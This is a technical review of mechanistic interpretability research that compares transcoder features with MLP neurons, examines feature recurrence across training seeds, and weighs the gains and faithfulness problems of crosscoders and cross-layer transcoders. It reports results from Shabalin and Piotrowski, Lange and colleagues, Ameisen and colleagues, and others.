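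Whether transcoders are better at finding the network's own units is harder to test in an ordinary network, because nobody knows what those units are. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoder features that don't resemble a single neuron vary more between training runs and don't match the MLP's Jacobian. The advantage seen in the sparse network, where neurons are the true units by design, may therefore carry over mainly to features that resemble neurons.

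A transcoder can also predict the MLP's output correctly by a different method from the MLP's. A preliminary note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread discusses this problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that a transcoder may rely on shortcuts or memorised cases and then fail on unfamiliar data. One proposed remedy is Jacobian matching, which adds a training penalty for differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the MLP's. Because of the rank limit, a plain transcoder with few active features could match the MLP's derivatives only roughly, so a skip path may be useful here too.

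Another experiment by Korznikov and colleagues could provide a more realistic test. They trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse block, which has 8,192, and it reproduced the block's output with an error of 7.8%. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the sparse ones, often with unrelated meanings. The dense neurons are therefore polysemantic, like those in ordinary models, but the units they combine are known. Training an SAE and a transcoder on this copy would show which better recovers the original 8,192 vectors when those vectors no longer correspond to single neurons in the block. Korznikov and colleagues do not report such a test.

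## How much of a transcoder is already in the neurons?

Many transcoder features are near copies of single neurons, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found in the closest comparison of the two so far. Neuron circuits can be about as small as SAE circuits, so they asked what a transcoder adds to the neurons a model already has. They conclude that most of what a transcoder reliably learns about an MLP block is the block's neurons. The evidence is strong for later layers and for transcoders trained with TopK, but weaker elsewhere.

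### Making two units out of a gated neuron

The models in the main tests come from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and all have gated MLP blocks. The activation of neuron $i$ is

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w^{\text{gate}}_i \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w^{\text{up}}_i \cdot x .$$

The function $\sigma$ returns roughly its input when that input is large and positive, and roughly zero when it is very negative. Strong activations therefore usually have a positive $g_i$, and then

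$$a_i \approx g_i u_i = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(g_i + u_i)^2 - (g_i - u_i)^2\big] .$$

The neuron is strongly positive on inputs along $w^{\text{gate}}_i + w^{\text{up}}_i$ and strongly negative on inputs along $w^{\text{gate}}_i - w^{\text{up}}_i$. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these directions the neuron's effective encoders. They split each neuron into two signed neurons, which write to the MLP output in opposite directions. Strong activations are positive and negative about equally often, so counting the neuron as one unit would group two kinds of input that may be unrelated.

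They then keep the $k$ largest activations on each token, usually 32, 64 or 128, and set the rest to zero. This works like a narrow transcoder. Each block of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons and so 20,480 signed neurons, while Google's public transcoders for the model have 262,144 features per layer. By the simple formula, with 7 bits for each strength, 64 signed neurons take about 1,365 bits and 64 transcoder features take 1,600, so comparing the two at the same active count gives the transcoder somewhat more bits.

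### Better predictions, worse reconstruction

Pruning alone works badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons have a reconstruction error above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski think the cause is a normalisation layer that Gemma 3 applies after the MLP. To correct for it, they trained a linear map on the pruned output $y_k$:

$$\hat{y} = W y_k + b .$$

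With this correction, the neurons had a lower behavioural error (KL divergence) than the transcoders, as they did in the other models. Their reconstruction error in Gemma 3 4B remained much higher than the transcoders'. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. The correction takes few bits to describe, since it has about 6.6 million weights per layer, compared with 671 million in the decoder of one of Google's transcoders.

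The neurons had an advantage in this test, however, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, which the test measured. They describe no such tuning for the transcoders. The choice of transcoder also matters a lot. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's transcoders had a KL divergence of 4.59 with 47 active features, while one that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained had a KL divergence of 0.77 with 64.

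It is also unclear whether neurons reconstruct worse than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried adding a skip path from the block's input, like the one in a skip transcoder. According to their appendix, the transcoders had lower reconstruction error than neurons with the linear map alone, but higher error than neurons with both the linear map and the skip path. Neurons with both corrections would then beat the transcoders on both measures, although the transcoders had no skip path.

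### Topics and two-word phrases

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested sparse probing on 113 classification tasks, covering subjects such as sentiment, toxicity and computer code. They scored classifiers by AUC, the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. Classifiers using a single neuron scored 0.03 to 0.07 higher than those using a single transcoder unit in all nine pairings of a model with a transcoder. With 16 units, the neurons' lead shrank to 0.01 to 0.03.

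These neurons were probably not pruned. The main text describes them as pruned, but the appendix describes the full set of signed activations. When Ye and colleagues kept only ten neurons per token, probing accuracy fell by six points, so pruning could have removed the lead here too.

The transcoders did better mainly on tasks that involve detecting a two-word phrase. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built 1,500 more such tasks, with phrases such as "social security" and "prime factors". The negative examples contain one of the two words without the other. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, and the best transcoder feature had 0.96 to 0.99.

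The text that most strongly activated each chosen unit contained the target phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and 0.0% of the neurons. Yet classifiers that used eight neurons had an AUC of at least 0.98. Neurons can therefore do well on sparse probing even if no single neuron represents the concept, which makes their win on the 113 tasks less impressive.

How well transcoders represent phrases depends on their training. In Qwen 3 4B, the strongest example contained the phrase for 21.7% of features from a Matryoshka transcoder but only 2.6% from an ordinary TopK one, although the two had similar AUCs. For neurons, the figure was 0.6% in Qwen and 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, possibly because Gemma has many more neurons. Gemma is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many small MLP blocks and runs only a few of them on each token.

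In the sort evaluations, neurons matched transcoder features only on their strongest activations. Learned features can have the same weakness. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* reports that many SAE features are interpretable only at high activations.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if it reads from and writes to nearly the same directions as a single neuron. If the feature has encoder vector $e$ and decoder vector $d$, the same neuron $i$ must satisfy

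$$|\cos(e,\; w^{\text{gate}}_i \pm w^{\text{up}}_i)| > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad |\cos(d,\; w^{\text{down}}_i)| > \tau ,$$

where the sign in the first condition is plus for one signed neuron and minus for the other, and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.6 or 0.7. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. In most transcoders, the neuron features form a tight cluster, separate from the rest.

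An earlier forum post, *Sparse MLP Distillation*, describes a similar split in a two-layer model trained on children's stories. Its author trained a sparse copy of an MLP, with four times as many neurons as the original. About 29% of the new neurons had almost the same output direction as an original neuron, which is roughly one copy per original neuron. The author also rated, from 0 to 4, how clearly each neuron or feature stood for one thing. The copies averaged 1.2, the other new neurons 2.8 and SAE features 3.2. A feature that copies a neuron may therefore be just as hard to explain as the neuron.

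The table gives the share of neuron features in 13 public transcoders. The dictionary share and the first activation share use a layer two-thirds of the way through each model and a threshold of 0.6. The last two columns average the activation share over the first and second halves of the layers, using a threshold of 0.7. The last two rows are cross-layer transcoders.

| Model | Active count | Share of dictionary | Share of activations | First half of layers | Second half of layers |
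|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 45 | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 148 | 9.1% | 57.5% | 46% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47 | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 154 | 12.7% | 66.6% | 41% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41 | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 19 | 4.5% | 47.1% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 35 | 8.0% | 56.1% | 39% | 51% |
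| Qwen 3 8B | 44 | 9.3% | 56.6% | 42% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 56 | 11.8% | 57.7% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 39.4% | 64.9% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9 | 28.7% | 49.3% | 43% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7 | 13.0% | 38.0% | 10% | 25% |

Neuron features are a minority of every dictionary, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as other features, so they account for a much larger share of activations than of features. This is compatible with Ye and colleagues' finding that most transcoder features don't resemble any neuron, because they counted each feature once, however often it fired.

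In the Gemma 3 family, both shares at two-thirds depth rise with model size. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the rise in the dictionary share to larger models having more neurons while the transcoders stay the same width. That can explain only part of the rise, because the 27B model has about three times as many neurons per block as the 1B model but six times the dictionary share. The 27B model has more than two neuron features for every signed neuron, compared with about one in the 1B model.

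### Do the other features match the MLP's computation?

A transcoder feature that does not copy a neuron could describe something the MLP does, such as several neurons working together, or it could be a shortcut that the MLP does not use. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example of such a shortcut. A layer computes the absolute value of each coordinate separately, as $\text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$, and a transcoder normally finds these two parts. But if one input, with ones in its first three coordinates, makes up 5% of the training data, the transcoder also learns a feature that detects this whole input and outputs the answer. The transcoder's output is correct, even though the layer has no such feature.

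The Jacobian reveals the difference. In the real layer, each output depends only on its own input coordinate. In the transcoder, the first three outputs depend on all three of the first coordinates when the repeated input appears. To measure such differences in real models, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, treat the two Jacobians as long vectors and take their cosine similarity:

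$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_{jk} (J_{\text{TC}})_{jk}\,(J_{\text{MLP}})_{jk}}{\|J_{\text{TC}}\|\;\|J_{\text{MLP}}\|} .$$

A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active feature, so Shabalin and Piotrowski could score any group of features separately. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about 0.3 for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for the remaining features. The remaining features account for a large share of the activations in this layer, so having fewer terms in the sum doesn't fully explain their lower alignment. Other late layers and larger Gemma models gave similar results.

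An alignment of 0.3 is still low, since even after the best rescaling, a matrix with that alignment accounts for only $0.3^2$, or 9%, of the squared size of the MLP's Jacobian. Pruned neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than transcoders in late layers at the same active count. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match, because if a concept is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian should have one large component for that concept and nine small ones for other things those neurons represent. This may explain why all the scores are low, but not why the features that don't copy neurons score so much lower, since a real feature of this kind should still match the large component.

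The Jacobian, however, describes only the response to infinitesimal changes. Changing a word in the prompt switches some features on and others off, and the Jacobian at the original input doesn't capture this. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they did not test faithfulness under larger changes.

One of their case studies does involve a larger change. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a public transcoder that write to the same small subspace as those neurons. Of these, 63 had output directions close to the neurons' and 24 did not. They removed each group's contribution to the MLP output and measured the model's accuracy on addition.

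| Features removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 24 less similar to neurons | no noticeable change |
| The 63 similar to neurons | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

The 24 seem to contribute to addition, although Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. Removing them along with the 63 lowers the score by 45 points more than removing the 63 alone. The two groups may partly duplicate each other, in which case removing only the 24 would have little effect.

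### Do the same features return after retraining?

If a feature is a property of the network, training a second dictionary from a different random start should find it again. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that this often doesn't happen with SAEs. They trained several SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

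In Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42% of them, and in Llama 3.1 8B, two with 131,000 features shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were easy to explain, such as one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, whose explanation scored 0.865 on detection. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

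Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Width | Recurring features | Neuron features among them | Others among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

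About nine in ten transcoder features that resemble a neuron recur at every width, compared with fewer than one in ten of the other features. SAEs on the MLP output show the same pattern. In a pair of these SAEs with 262,144 features each, 83% of the features that resembled a neuron recurred, compared with 1.2% of the rest.

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that widening a transcoder finds few new stable features. But the number of recurring features that do not copy neurons grows fivefold across the table, and at the largest width they outnumber the neuron features. With JumpReLU, they are a large majority even at a width of 262,000, where about 67,000 features recur and only 13,000 features, recurring or not, are neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain this group. The JumpReLU exception matters because nearly all of the 13 public transcoders use JumpReLU. The result also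 agrees with Paulo and Belrose, who found that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than ReLU SAEs do.

How often a feature fires may also affect whether it recurs. Neuron features fire far more often than the rest, and Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent features were the most likely to have counterparts in every SAE. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not compare the recurrence of neuron features with that of other features that fire equally often.

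A feature that fails to recur across training runs may still describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that the features that rarely recurred lay in much the same subspace each time. They reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 directions almost perfectly in every run, but divided up the plane differently from run to run. An unstable feature may therefore be one of several equally good ways to describe a real part of the activations. Recurrence is still a useful check, because when they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few features were stable, even though explanations of those SAEs' features could score well.

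### How far do features move from their random start?

Shabalin and Piotrowski also saved the random starting weights of two TopK transcoders with 262,000 features. After training, the encoders of neuron features had a median similarity of about zero to their starting directions. For the other features, the median was 0.48, and many were above 0.8, which suggests that training left those features partly arbitrary.

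A similarity of 0.48 still leaves plenty of room for learning, because a vector can have that similarity to its random start and also a similarity of $\sqrt{1 - 0.48^2} \approx 0.88$ to a learned direction orthogonal to that start. Short training may also partly explain the effect. These transcoders were trained on about 490 million tokens, whereas Paulo and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion, and Paulo and Belrose found that longer training made SAEs from different seeds more alike. The effect also mostly disappeared with JumpReLU, where most features that still fired had moved far from their start, including those that did not copy neurons.

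When the encoders were initialised at neuron directions instead of random ones, the share of features whose encoders had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. With 32 active features, the KL divergence fell from 1.29 to 1.16 and the reconstruction error rose from 0.195 to 0.209. The two dictionaries perform almost equally well despite this difference, so the training objective only loosely determines which directions the features read from. The number of neuron features therefore depends on how the transcoder was initialised as well as on how the MLP works.

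### Where the line falls

The share of neuron features also depends on the threshold. Neuron features make up more than half of activations in 10 of the 13 transcoders at two-thirds depth with a threshold of 0.6, but in only seven when averaged over the second half of the layers with a threshold of 0.7. Some evidence supports a threshold near 0.7. Shabalin and Piotrowski took features in Gemma 3 4B whose decoders closely matched a neuron, and used the neuron's activation to predict whether the feature fired. The median AUC was about 0.98 when the encoder similarity was between 0.7 and 0.85, but about 0.66 when it was between 0.5 and 0.7.

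Features below the threshold may still be related to neurons. For a typical feature in layer 22, the most similar neuron was among the 128 most active neurons on about 64% of the tokens where the feature fired, compared with roughly 1% by chance. Some of these features may be combinations of a few neurons.

The conclusion is weakest for early layers. For all nine transcoders in that test, neuron features made up at least 38% of the nodes in attribution graphs in the last third of the layers, but no more than 33% in the first third. The transcoders' large advantage in representing two-word phrases was also in early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy.

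### Separating the uses of a neuron

Translating the Russian word for "red" with Gemma 3 4B shows what a transcoder can add. Three neurons in layer 22 respond to the Russian word, but none represents only red. One fires on "red" and "transparent", another on various colours and the word "color", and the third on words that sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy".

A TopK transcoder had features whose strongest activations were all on "red". The decoder direction of one of them was close to a weighted sum of four neurons, with most of the weight on the first two. Its similarity to the sum was 0.85, compared with 0.73 to the first neuron alone. This transcoder seems to have separated a meaning that the neurons mix together. But in Google's transcoder for the same layer, the only relevant features were copies of three neurons, including one that still mixed "red" with "transparent". Shabalin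 and Piotrowski treat the case as preliminary evidence.

Separating a neuron's uses may not require a transcoder. For each of 50 random neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski grouped the tokens on which it fired strongly, either by transcoder features or by running K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on the activity of the other neurons. In a sort evaluation on pairs of these groups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 93.3% of the time for the K-means groups, 93.7% for groups from a TopK transcoder, and 87.0% and 79.3% for groups from two of Google's transcoders.

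## What is gained by one dictionary for several layers?

An SAE or transcoder describes one layer, so a researcher needs a dictionary for every layer to describe a whole network. Many features in one layer's dictionary duplicate features in the next. Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders reduce this duplication by letting one feature describe several layers, and they need fewer active features for the same accuracy. However, Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* that cross-layer transcoders can leave out steps the network takes.

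### Why features repeat

Whatever a block writes to the residual stream stays there until a later block cancels it. A feature that enters the stream at layer 3 of an 18-layer network may still be present at layer 18, and if each layer has a separate SAE, every SAE from layer 3 to layer 18 needs its own entry for that feature.

In a small example from Lindsey and colleagues, features 1 and 2 are in the stream by layer $L$. The MLP blocks in layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into feature 3, which represents both being present, and all three persist to layer $L+4$. Separate SAEs for these five layers need features 1 and 2 five times each and feature 3 three times, or 13 entries in all. An ideal crosscoder needs only three. It also simplifies the causal graph, because most of the arrows between the 13 entries only connect a feature to its own copy in the next layer.

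The basic crosscoder is acausal because every feature reads from all the layers it writes to. It describes the activations compactly but cannot show how the network computed them, since a feature's contribution to layer 3 may depend on what the encoder read at layer 15. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this problem because its features never write to a layer before the one they read from.

The cross-layer transcoder also has a different target. It describes what the MLP blocks add to the stream rather than everything the stream contains, so information that merely persists across layers creates no duplicates. A neuron or per-layer transcoder feature that writes to the stream once can affect every later layer through the residual connection. Duplicates arise because later blocks often write the same thing again. Ameisen and colleagues found that the stream's vector grows longer from layer to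 layer in their 18-layer model, as it does in GPT-2 and Pythia. Normalisation layers divide by that length, so an early contribution fades unless later blocks amplify it. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature each time this happens, whereas one cross-layer feature can cover every repetition.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest a second reason for sharing a dictionary across layers, which they call cross-layer superposition. Two successive MLP blocks may work almost in parallel, each computing part of the same feature. A dictionary for either block alone would capture only part of the feature.

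### Crosscoders against separate SAEs

Lindsey and colleagues measured the gain by training an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at all layers of an 18-layer model and comparing it with 18 separate SAEs. They rescaled the activations so that each layer counted about equally, and used the same sparsity coefficient for both methods. They chose the best combination of dictionary size and training time for each compute budget.

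| Basis of comparison | Result | Main difference that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of features | Crosscoder has substantially lower loss | Each crosscoder feature has 18 times as many weights |
| Training compute | Crosscoder needs about twice as much for the same loss | Dictionary sizes can differ |
| Reconstruction error against total active count | Crosscoder does far better | Dictionary sizes can differ |

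The loss in the first two rows is the squared error plus the sparsity penalty, which is larger for features that span more layers. A feature that writes to 18 layers incurs about the same penalty as 18 single-layer SAE features of equal strength, so combining them into one feature does not in itself lower the loss. The crosscoder's loss is lower because it uses one dictionary entry for a persistent feature where the SAEs use up to 18, which leaves entries free for other features.

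Those entries take a lot of compute to train. Each training step of a crosscoder with $F$ features takes as much compute as a step for 18 SAEs with $F$ features each, or $18F$ features in total. Sharing makes up for most of this extra compute, but not all of it.

The last row comes closest to a comparison of description cost, because a description can give a shared feature's index and strength once instead of repeating them for each layer. Lindsey and colleagues call this benefit dramatic, but they show it only in plots. They also did not measure how replacing the activations affects the model's predictions. They report only anecdotally that crosscoder features seemed about as interpretable as SAE features.

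They note that clustering similar SAE features after training might achieve the same consolidation, although random variation between SAEs would make this difficult. No one seems to have tested crosscoders directly against neurons or principal components. PCA would be an informative comparison because Lindsey and colleagues attribute the crosscoder's gain to linear correlations between layers, which PCA can also exploit. A researcher could join the 18 activation vectors end to end and run PCA on the result. Each component would then have one coefficient for all 18 layers, as a crosscoder feature does.

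Restricting which layers a feature can read from or write to reduces the gain. When Lindsey and colleagues limited each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, widening the window moved the loss fairly evenly from that of separate SAEs to that of the full crosscoder, so no window size was clearly the best trade-off. They also tried a causal version, in which each feature read from one layer and reconstructed that layer and all later ones. It needed three to four times as many features as the acausal crosscoder to perform as well.

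### How many layers does a feature use?

Most of the crosscoder's features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually. Their directions changed from layer to layer, though less than expected by chance. A single direction for the whole network would miss this change, which is a reason to give each feature a separate decoder vector for every layer.

A smaller experiment suggests where the drift comes from. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder that read the stream before an MLP block and reconstructed both that vector and the block's output. Its features fell into three groups, which helped reconstruct almost only the input, almost only the output, or both. For features in the last group, the input and output directions were only weakly similar on average. The block therefore seems to change the direction of many features without changing what they represent.

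A feature that writes to many layers may still read from only a few. *fmxcoders* (2026) tests this in Pythia-410M by removing one layer's information at a time and measuring how much each feature's activation changes. In standard crosscoders, decoder norms were spread widely across layers, but one or two layers effectively determined the average feature's activation.

If a feature persists through ten layers, reading it from one of them may be enough to reconstruct all ten without lengthening the code. But if two blocks each compute half of a feature, the encoder should depend on both. Decoder vectors spread across many layers are therefore weak evidence of cross-layer superposition, because a feature that only persists can have them too. *fmxcoders* proposes a crosscoder variant that imposes a shared structure on the weights across layers and masks some layers during training. The two changes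 together made features depend on more layers, but the shared structure alone did not.

### Replacing every MLP block

Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with per-layer transcoders and neurons in an 18-layer model with 17 MLP blocks. Their dictionaries had between 300,000 and 10 million features in total. The largest cross-layer transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% and averaged 88 active features per token. By the simple formula, its code takes about 2,700 bits for all 17 blocks. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7% with 235 active features.

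Ameisen and colleagues then replaced all the MLP blocks at once, so each layer's features were computed from the imperfect outputs of the layers before. With the largest cross-layer transcoder, the 18-layer model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features did worse. The 50% figure, which still appears in the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, probably understates the agreement on ordinary text, because the test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

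The sort evaluation and a second test, the contrastive evaluation, measured legibility. In the contrastive evaluation, Claude writes two prompts that differ in one important respect. It is then shown text that activates a feature that fired on only one of the prompts, and guesses which one. Cross-layer transcoders scored higher than per-layer ones on both tests, and both kinds of transcoder scored much higher than neurons. The scores appear only in plots.

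Ameisen and colleagues also built attribution graphs, in which nodes are features and edges are their direct effects on one another. For a given prompt, they held the attention patterns fixed and added each layer's reconstruction error back as a separate node, so that the graph accounted for the exact output. They used three measures:

- Path length is the average number of steps from the input tokens to the prediction.
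- Completeness is the share of the inputs to nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the prediction, that comes from features or tokens and not from error nodes.
- The replacement score is the share of influence on the prediction that can be followed all the way back to the input tokens without reaching an error node.

Cross-layer transcoders did better on average over 260 prompts, though these averages are also shown only in plots. Ameisen and colleagues give exact figures for two individual prompts, using 10 million features of each kind.

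| Measure | Prompt | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | An analogy about capital cities | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, but the replacement scores differ widely. The cross-layer transcoder's shorter paths could explain most of the difference in replacement scores. Suppose 80% of the influence at every step comes from features or tokens. A two-step path then keeps $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of the influence, and a four-step path keeps $0.8^4 = 41\%$. A cross-layer transcoder can therefore have a much higher replacement score even if its features are hardly more accurate at any single step.

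For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer graph shortens the path by replacing them with features in layer 1. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other in turn, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show. If this happens in the real network, the simpler cross-layer graph misrepresents the mechanism.

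Dictionaries with the same number of features can also differ in description cost. With 17 blocks, a cross-layer transcoder has nine times as many decoder weights as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also compared the two at equal training compute, and found the cross-layer version better on some measures and about equal on others.

Results from vision models suggest that the benefit of sharing depends on the kind of token. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained cross-layer transcoders on two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The transcoders recovered 85% to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs, averaged over layers. They could replace the MLP blocks in later layers while preserving classification accuracy. They could also do so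 in every layer if they replaced the outputs only for the token that summarises the whole image. The outputs for that token depended on features from many earlier layers. For the tokens that represent patches of an image, each layer's output came mostly from features of that same layer, so the layers have little to share.

### Neurons chosen by activation size

For their neuron baseline, Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron below an activation threshold to zero, and they tried a range of thresholds. When the threshold was high enough that the remaining neurons were about as legible as the features in their smallest dictionaries, this damaged the model's behaviour much more than using either kind of transcoder did. They concluded that transcoders beat thresholded neurons when legibility, the number of active units and reconstruction error are considered together.

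Ameisen and colleagues discarded every neuron below the activation threshold before tracing influence through their neuron graphs. Selecting by activation can remove weakly active neurons that matter a great deal to the prediction, and keep strongly active ones that write in directions that don't affect it. Arora and colleagues instead ranked neurons by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on the answer, which is how they obtained their small circuits.

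The threshold may also have put neurons at a disadvantage. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that typical activation size varies a lot between layers in some models, so they select neurons separately in each layer. A single threshold could keep too many neurons in one layer and too few in another. It also removes every negative activation, which would be a serious loss in a model with gated MLP blocks.

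Ameisen and colleagues' result also holds for pruned neurons in Gemma 3 4B, but Shabalin and Piotrowski reversed it for behavioural error by adding a trained linear map. Ameisen and colleagues had compared a trained dictionary with neurons that had no training to make up for the ones removed. Their result therefore shows that thresholding alone is a poor way to simplify a network, but leaves open whether neurons are poor units for tracing a prediction.

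### Skipping a step

To test whether a cross-layer transcoder can miss real steps, Lange and colleagues built a two-layer network by hand. It has four inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is $+1$. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

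The second layer combines them as $\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ equals 1, and if $c$ and $d$ differ, either $g$ or $h$ equals 1. The sum reaches 2 only if both pairs differ, so the second layer needs the results of the first.

With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four features each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is true, and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. Four others handled the cases in which one of the pairs matched. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed the outputs perfectly, but their second-layer features read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real second layer does.

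Intervening on the network between the layers would expose the difference. Suppose $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=1$ and $d=-1$. Then $e$ and $g$ are both 1, so the answer is true. Erasing $e$ after the first layer changes the real network's answer to false. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first-layer features have already determined the answer, so erasing $e$ does not change it. A plot of reconstruction error against active count would not show this fault.

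Lange and colleagues argue that training encourages such shortcuts. In the version used by Ameisen and colleagues, a feature with activation $a_i$ incurs the penalty

$$\lambda \tanh\big(c\,\|W_i\|\,a_i\big),$$

where $\|W_i\|$ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. If a feature writes to nine layers with vectors of length 1, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{9} = 3$, whereas nine separate features would have a total length of 9. The tanh function also levels off at 1, so writing to more layers eventually adds almost nothing to the penalty. TopK transcoders have no penalty on decoder vectors at all. In each case, extending an early feature to later layers is cheaper than activating a new feature there.

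To fix this, Lange and colleagues propose measuring the length of each decoder vector separately and then adding the lengths, as Lindsey and colleagues did for their crosscoders. One reader tried this on cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 and reported little change in how active features were spread across layers, so the way the lengths are combined may not be the main cause of the problem.

### Do real models lose steps this way?

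The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer. In cross-layer graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the prediction came from features in the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs it was spread fairly evenly across layers.

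Their theory predicts this, but a faithful cross-layer transcoder would also favour early layers to some extent, because it is meant to replace a chain of repeated features with one feature at the start of the chain. In Gemma, the two kinds of transcoder also came from different teams, so other training differences could have contributed.

Lange and colleagues give more specific evidence in a case study of the MIT software licence, where Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" almost with certainty after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, some features promote forms of the word "sell" and others promote present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. When they multiplied the activations of the present-tense features by $-0.7$, the model predicted "selling" instead. The same intervention had a similar effect on a licence they had made up, so the features are not specific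 to the memorised text. The features also fired in the expected place on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs, and on none of 20 controls.

Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these verb features in the cross-layer graph. Its features for "sell" and for the commas in the list connected mainly to features in the first two layers, as if the model had looked up the memorised phrase. The per-layer graph suggests that the model relies largely on general grammar and that memorisation adds a correction. The steering results support the per-layer account, at least for this feature. But this is one prompt, and the cross-layer transcoder may have missed the feature for some other reason, such as limited size or training. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the true circuit, and that some of the intermediate steps could be artefacts of the per-layer transcoders.

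Ameisen and colleagues had already run a broader test of faithfulness on their 18-layer model. They changed the activation of an early feature and compared the effects in the real model with those in the version built from transcoder features, with attention patterns fixed in both. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but agreement worsened over later layers. Larger dictionaries seemed slightly less faithful, even though they reconstructed better.

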